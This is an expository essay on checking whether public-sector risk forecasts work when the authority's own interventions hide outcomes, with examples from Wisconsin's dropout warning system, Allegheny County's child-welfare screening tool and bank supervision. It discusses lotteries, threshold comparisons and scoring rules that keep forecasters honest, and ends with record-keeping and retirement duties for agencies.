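In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model could do better than its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The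 company could therefore measure how many defaults the model would have prevented, but not how many good borrowers its officers had turned away.

An authority can always see whether a city or bank failed, but only under the treatment it received. If the authority acts on every flag, it can count the failures it missed but not its false alarms, because a flagged institution that survives may have been saved by the intervention. The AFST's developers could train the model only on reports that the county had investigated, so they had no outcomes for the other reports, and the outcomes they did have may have been affected by the investigation.

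Checking a forecast is harder when the model's own scores determine which outcomes are recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory of forecasts that change the data they predict to cases where the decision-maker sees an outcome only if the model's score passed a threshold. An agency that retrains only on those cases is using a sample selected by its previous model's scores.

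Comparing results before and after an agency adopts a tool is the easiest check, but it is weak. Pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67 percent since the state began using an algorithm to assess defendants' risk in 2017. Liu and colleagues caution that agencies often adopt such tools with other reforms that also reduce jail populations, so the tool's effect is hard to isolate.

### Lotteries

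Random assignment gives the clearest answer because it makes the two groups alike in everything except the help, including things nobody recorded. It also leaves some cities or families without help they need, but this is a much weaker objection when the authority can't help everyone anyway, because a lottery among cases with similar scores then denies help to no more of them than any other method would.

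An agency can also randomize who sees the forecast, as Grimon and Mills did in Colorado, and leave every decision to its staff. D'Amour explains a 2025 result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this design more informative than it looks. Suppose a county sends 1,000 reports to screeners who don't see a risk score and 1,000 to screeners who do. Each group dismisses 600 reports. Among the dismissed children, 60 later come to harm in the group without scores and 45 in the group with them, so the score prevented 15 misses.

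The score also prevented 15 needless investigations, although nobody can tell which families were spared. Because of the lottery, both groups contain about the same number of families who would be fine if left alone. The county doesn't know that number, but it knows that 540 of them were left alone in the first group and 555 in the second. The difference of 15 must be families in the first group whom screeners without the score investigated needlessly.

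This reasoning assumes that what happens to a dismissed family depends only on the dismissal, not on how the screener reached it, and that a decision about one case doesn't affect other cases. The second assumption is reasonable for families but doubtful for banks, because closing one bank can frighten depositors at others.

The same trial can't show exactly how well the model would do without screeners. If screeners investigated 100 families that the model would have dismissed, then letting the model decide alone might add 100 misses, remove 100 needless investigations, or produce any mix of the two. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range of possible results by combining evidence from both groups, but they can't reduce it to a single answer.

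Trials must be very large when failures are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that extra examinations cut a bank's risk of failure from 5 to 2.5 percent, supervisors would need about 900 banks in each group. With 225 flagged banks a year, as in the earlier example, the trial would take eight years.

### Just above and just below a threshold

When an authority acts at a fixed threshold, it chooses almost at random among cases close to that threshold. A student with a 78.4 percent predicted chance of graduating is hardly different from one at 78.6 percent, but if the threshold is 78.5, only the first gets the label. If the label helps, graduation rates should be higher just below the threshold than just above it.

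*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a system that Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched in 2012. The system gave each middle school student a score for their chance of graduating from high school on time, based on attendance, suspensions, test scores, race, family income and facts about the school. Each score had a margin of error, about three points for most students. The system labeled students "high risk" if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, and the state advised, but did not require, schools to help them first.

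The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the threshold, using 1,888 students within one point of it, and measured the gap where the lines met. They estimated that a high-risk label, compared with a moderate one, raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large effect, about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated effect of a moderate label compared with a low one was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

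Two earlier randomized trials of such systems were no more encouraging. One, in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 students, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or in the share of students with low grades. The other, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

The comparison works only if nothing else changes at the threshold and nobody can deliberately move a case across it. It also needs many cases near the threshold, which is why the results were so uncertain even for a system that scored some 215,000 students over four cohorts. It measures the effect only for those nearby cases, and a student at 78 percent may respond to tutoring very differently from one at 30 percent.

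The study can still help to answer whether the errors of Wisconsin's dropout warning system could be due to the help that flagged students got. An interviewer asked the reporter Todd Feathers that question on PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*. Feathers had reported that the system was wrong about three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time.

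Most of the students who graduated on time despite a high-risk label were probably false alarms, and only a few graduated because of the label. Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 70 percent of students labeled high-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and 97 percent of those labeled low-risk. If the label added 4.8 percentage points, about 65 percent of the high-risk group would have graduated on time without it. Even at the top of the interval for that estimate, 58 percent would have. This conclusion would not hold if help worked far better for students well below the threshold than for those near it.

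False alarms do harm even when the response is only extra attention. Kennise Perry, a former student, told The Markup for *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that schools using such labels are "not even giving them a chance". Feathers told PBS that the state had deliberately accepted many false alarms to catch nearly everyone who would drop out. But only about half of the students who failed to graduate on time had been labeled high risk. This estimate comes from the graduation rates and the shares of students labeled high risk (about 11 percent) and moderate risk (6 percent).

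The scores were also much too low. About 80 percent of White students with a score of about 35 graduated, as did about 80 percent of non-White students with a score close to 60. These gaps of 45 and 20 points are far larger than any plausible effect of the label. A school starting with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

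Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores at all. Ten percent of Wisconsin's dropouts came from five schools. A model that used only facts about schools and districts picked out a group of students at least as suitable for help as those with the lowest individual scores. So a check on a forecast should compare it with the cheapest alternative, which in Wisconsin was to send money to struggling schools. The researchers warn against applying this finding to places whose social makeup and geography may be very different, such as New York City.

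### Officials who differ by chance

Even without a lottery, chance sometimes decides which official gets a case. Correia and colleagues used the rotation between federal and state bank examiners as this kind of chance assignment. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a version of this approach, called contraction, for testing a model against people.

Suppose two officials each get 1,000 similar cases. The lenient one leaves 900 alone, and 90 of those fail. The strict one leaves 800 alone, and 70 fail. We can test the model using only observed outcomes by removing the 100 cases it ranks as riskiest from the lenient official's 900. If 50 of the remaining 800 failed, the model would have missed 50 failures, compared with the strict official's 70, while acting on the same number of cases.

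The method needs officials who differ widely in leniency and get comparable cases. It can't test a model that would leave more cases alone than the most lenient official did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same differences to train a model, because a case with no recorded outcome under one official might have had one under another. An agency that wants to use either method should keep assigning cases to whoever is free. If supervisors give the hardest cases to their most experienced staff, which is often sensible, the comparison fails.

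### Estimating what would have happened without help

Without a lottery, threshold or rotation, the authority has to estimate what would have happened to the institutions it helped if it had not helped them. Suppose officials chose which 50 of the 100 cities to help, and mostly chose weak ones. They left alone 10 of the 50 weak cities, 5 of which failed, and 40 of the 50 strong cities, 4 of which failed. In total, 9 of the 50 cities without help failed, or 18 percent, so a forecast of 30 percent again looks too high.

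The cities left alone are mostly strong, so each weak city left alone must count as five weak cities, and each strong one as 1.25 strong cities. Of the cities left alone, five weak ones and four strong ones failed. The estimated number of failures if no city had been helped is therefore 5 × 5 + 4 × 1.25, or 30 of the 100 cities.

A more reliable method combines these weights with a model of the risk. For each city it takes

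predicted risk without help + (outcome − predicted risk) / chance of being left alone

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the second part counts only for cities that officials did leave alone. Suppose a model predicts a 40 percent risk for weak cities and 10 percent for strong ones, which averages 25 percent. Among the 10 weak cities left alone it expected 4 failures and there were 5, so the correction adds one failure with a weight of five. The total comes to 30 again, although the model was wrong about weak cities. Statisticians call this method doubly robust, because it gives the right answer on average if either the predicted risks or the chances of being left alone are right.

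In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline to build two models of the chance that someone would report the family again within six months. They trained one on all the calls, as is standard, and the other only on calls that the county had dismissed. The second model therefore estimated the risk if nobody investigates, which is what a screener needs to know.

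The standard check compares forecasts with what happened. By that check, the first model was well calibrated and the second exaggerated the risk. The doubly robust check gave the opposite result because it allowed for families whose risk had fallen after the county stepped in. In a simulation of 100,000 cases, where the researchers knew the true answer, the worse model also scored better on the standard check.

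The county was investigating about half of its calls. If it had used the first model to choose the same share, it would have dismissed nearly half of the calls that had led to a foster placement, compared with about 27 percent under the second model. The standard check also made the second model look unfair to Black families, because the county had investigated them more often and the investigations had lowered their observed risk. A bias audit that ignores the agency's actions can therefore make the better model look worse.

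The results have two weaknesses. The models predict new reports, a target that the AFST's developers dropped. Coston and colleagues had no alternative, since they couldn't observe placements for families that nobody investigated. The comparison with foster placements also assumes that caseworkers generally remove the right children.

The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which no test can confirm. Coston and colleagues think this is reasonable for the hotline, where the county records more than 1,000 facts about each call, including the worker's rating of the danger. It is much less reasonable when a state official helps a city after an unrecorded phone call from its worried treasurer. The method also requires that every kind of case have some chance of being left alone. If the state helps all the weakest cities, the records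 can't show what would have happened to them without help.

### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action the authority might take, which avoids some of this trouble. Under the aid rule described earlier, no single published number could be right, but a forecast of 80 percent without aid and 10 percent with it is right whether or not the state sends the money.

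*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecast conditional on an action must affect the outcome only through that action. Otherwise, in some situations no correct forecast exists. "This bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the regulator does nothing" can have this problem, because depositors may read it and rush to withdraw their money. The forecaster then has to either add a second condition, such as that depositors do not rush to withdraw, or keep the forecast from them.

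There must also be no hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome, as when a state helps cities that are in more trouble than their accounts show. Boeken and colleagues concede that their condition may be hard to justify in practice. It seems plausible for a confidential bank rating, but much less so for a published list of weak cities.

### Scoring the branch that happened

The usual way to mark a probability forecast is the squared error from the earlier bank-run example, which forecasters call the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a forecast f and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it is

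(f − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores 1. If the true probability is p, the average score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is largest when the event's probability is 50 percent. Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid this second part.

A conditional forecast can be scored the same way, but only on the branch that occurred. If a city's forecast chance of failure was 30 percent without help and 10 percent with it, and the city got help and survived, the score is (0.10 − 0)², or 0.01. The 30 percent is not scored because nobody knows what would have happened without help. The table scores three ways of forecasting the 100 cities in the original lottery.

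| Forecast | 50 cities without help | 50 cities with help | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent for every city | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 percent for every city | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 30 percent without help, 10 percent with it | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The conditional forecast scores best. But among forecasters who gave one number, the one who said 20 percent scores better than the one who said 30, although 30 percent was the true risk without help and no city in either group had a 20 percent risk. An agency that hires forecasters on plain Brier scores would pick the wrong one of these two, and would then underestimate the danger to cities it decides not to help.

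### When accuracy rewards the wrong outcome

Scoring only one branch creates a problem because the forecast can influence which branch is scored. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which can be restated for a city. Suppose the city's risk of default is 50 percent if the state imposes a recovery plan and 75 percent if it doesn't. The state will choose the option with the lower forecast risk.

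An honest forecaster reports both numbers, the state imposes the plan, and the expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst an honest forecast can get. A dishonest forecaster claims that the risk with the plan is 80 percent, so the state leaves the city alone. The forecast of a 75 percent risk without the plan is correct, and its expected score is about 0.19. The dishonest forecaster gets a better score by making default more likely. The lie doesn't hurt the score, because the plan never happens and the forecast about it is never scored.

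If an agency compares several vendors and keeps the one with the best record, it may be choosing the one whose forecasts push cases toward predictable outcomes, even if no one intends this. Failure is often more predictable than recovery, since it is easier to be sure that an unaided city will default than to guess whether a rescue will work.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and offer two ways around it. The first is to reward the forecaster mainly for the result the authority wants, with an accuracy bonus too small to make it worth steering the outcome to match the forecast. If avoiding default is worth 1, the honest forecaster above gets 0.5 on average and the dishonest one 0.25, so honesty remains the better choice if the bonus is always below 0.25. But the authority has to put its goals into a formula, much as Michigan did when it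 judged Flint's managers by the budget.

The second way is to subtract the unpredictable part of the score, so that a correct forecast of a hard case and a correct forecast of an easy one both average zero. For a group of n similar cases with the same action, with forecast f and observed failure rate r, the estimate is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

The small correction at the end allows for chance variation in the observed rate. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the authority toward an action whose outcome is easy to predict, but still isn't penalized for lying about the action not taken. The authority needs at least two comparable cases for each action it takes and, in practice, many more to assess a single forecaster.

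### Making two forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) instead proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each according to how much better it does than the others. If a forecaster steers the authority toward a case that is easy to predict, its rivals find the case just as easy, so its lead doesn't change.

Suppose the same city has two forecasters, and for each action the state believes whichever forecast is more favorable. Forecaster A lies and gives an 80 percent risk with the plan, while forecaster B honestly gives 50 percent. The state believes B and imposes the plan. A's expected Brier score is 0.34 and B's is 0.25, so A loses by 0.09. If both tell the same lie, the state does not impose the plan and they tie. But a shared lie is unstable, because either forecaster could switch to the truth, get the plan adopted and win by 0.09.

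Hudson proves that, with scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment can make forecasters honest about the best action when the authority always takes it. In experiments, small neural networks trained only for accuracy learned to predict the results of chosen actions well but those of other actions badly, and the simulated decision-maker who relied on them stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both the networks' accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

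These were toy experiments with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, and the proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, whereas real forecasters know different things. A forecaster also neither gains nor loses by telling a modest lie about an action the authority doesn't take. And two vendors who train on the same records of past bank failures will share blind spots. Both might miss a bank with interest-rate losses, and the payment rule would score them equally. The scheme deals with manipulation, but an authority still needs some other check on whether its forecasters are any good.

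### Duties that hold an agency to its forecasts

All of these methods depend on records that agencies often don't keep. An agency's first duty is to keep a dated log that records, for each case, the forecast with and without action, the model's version, what the authority did and why, and later the outcome. Nobody should be able to change an entry afterwards. Wisconsin's log of dropout forecasts didn't meet this standard. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the state released preliminary scores at the start of each school year so that schools could plan, then replaced them when fuller data arrived and kept only the final ones. Few students' labels changed, but the record doesn't show exactly what schools saw when they made their plans.

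Organizations that run forecasting contests already log every prediction with its date, because a contest needs that record. New York's comptroller publishes dated scores for named governments, so outsiders can check the labels against later events, although the scores aren't probabilities. The EU's AI Act will require record-keeping for the uses it calls high-risk. US bank supervisors' ratings are confidential, but the supervisors have stored them for decades, which made the study by Correia and colleagues possible.

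The agency's second duty is to publish its false alarms and misses, and to acknowledge that some false alarms can't be known. Suppose the state had flagged 100 of 1,000 cities, and those 100 were the ones in the lottery.

| Group | Cities | Failed | What the agency can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and left alone | 50 | 15 | 35 false alarms |
| Flagged and helped | 50 | 5 | About 35 false alarms, estimated from the row above |
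| Not flagged | 900 | 9 | 9 misses |

Without a lottery or one of its substitutes, the agency would have no estimate for the second row and should say so. If it reported all 45 surviving cities in that row as successes, it would be taking credit for 35 that would have survived anyway.

When a bank failure costs the insurance fund a large amount, the law requires the supervising agency's inspector general to review it, as the Federal Reserve's did after Silicon Valley Bank, so the public learns about the worst misses. No inspector general reviews sound banks that spent a year answering unnecessary demands. Seru's proposal that supervisors explain why they ignored a flag would also cover only misses.

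The third duty is independent validation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to have someone other than a model's developers check it and compare its forecasts with outcomes. Supervisors could reasonably be expected to do the same with their own forecasts. Allegheny County paid Stanford researchers to evaluate the AFST, but few agencies have commissioned such a review. Wisconsin gave outside researchers nearly a decade of data, and they measured an AUC of 0.80, below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system. Hospitals were already using the sepsis model when outsiders tested it and found that it missed two thirds of cases.

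Agencies seem least likely to meet the fourth duty, which is to have a rule for retiring a model. By September 2023, journalists and researchers had been criticizing Wisconsin's system for months, and a department spokesman told García Mathewson (2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*) that the state was studying it and considering changes. The state withdrew the scores on October 12. In its letter to school districts, Wisconsin DPI called this a pause to explore tools that meet schools' current needs, and did not mention accuracy or whether the labels had helped anyone. Illinois and Oregon also stopped using their child welfare tools after criticism, and there is no sign that either had set a standard for doing so beforehand.

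A rule based on AUC would be simple but dangerous, because AUC can fall when the authority's help is working. The authority would do better to check calibration among the cases it left alone, and to measure separately whether acting on the forecast helps. It also has to decide in advance what to do if the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Wisconsin. If the rule there had been to retire a model only once researchers had shown it to be useless, the dropout scores would have stayed, because a gain of 11 points was still possible. They would have ended if the rule had required researchers to show a benefit.

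Whether use of a forecast continues by default should depend on what the forecast does to people. A state that offers free budget advice to cities with bad scores can reasonably continue until someone shows that the advice is useless. A county that sends investigators into homes needs much stronger justification, so its model should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after five years, unless an independent evaluation has found that children are better off.
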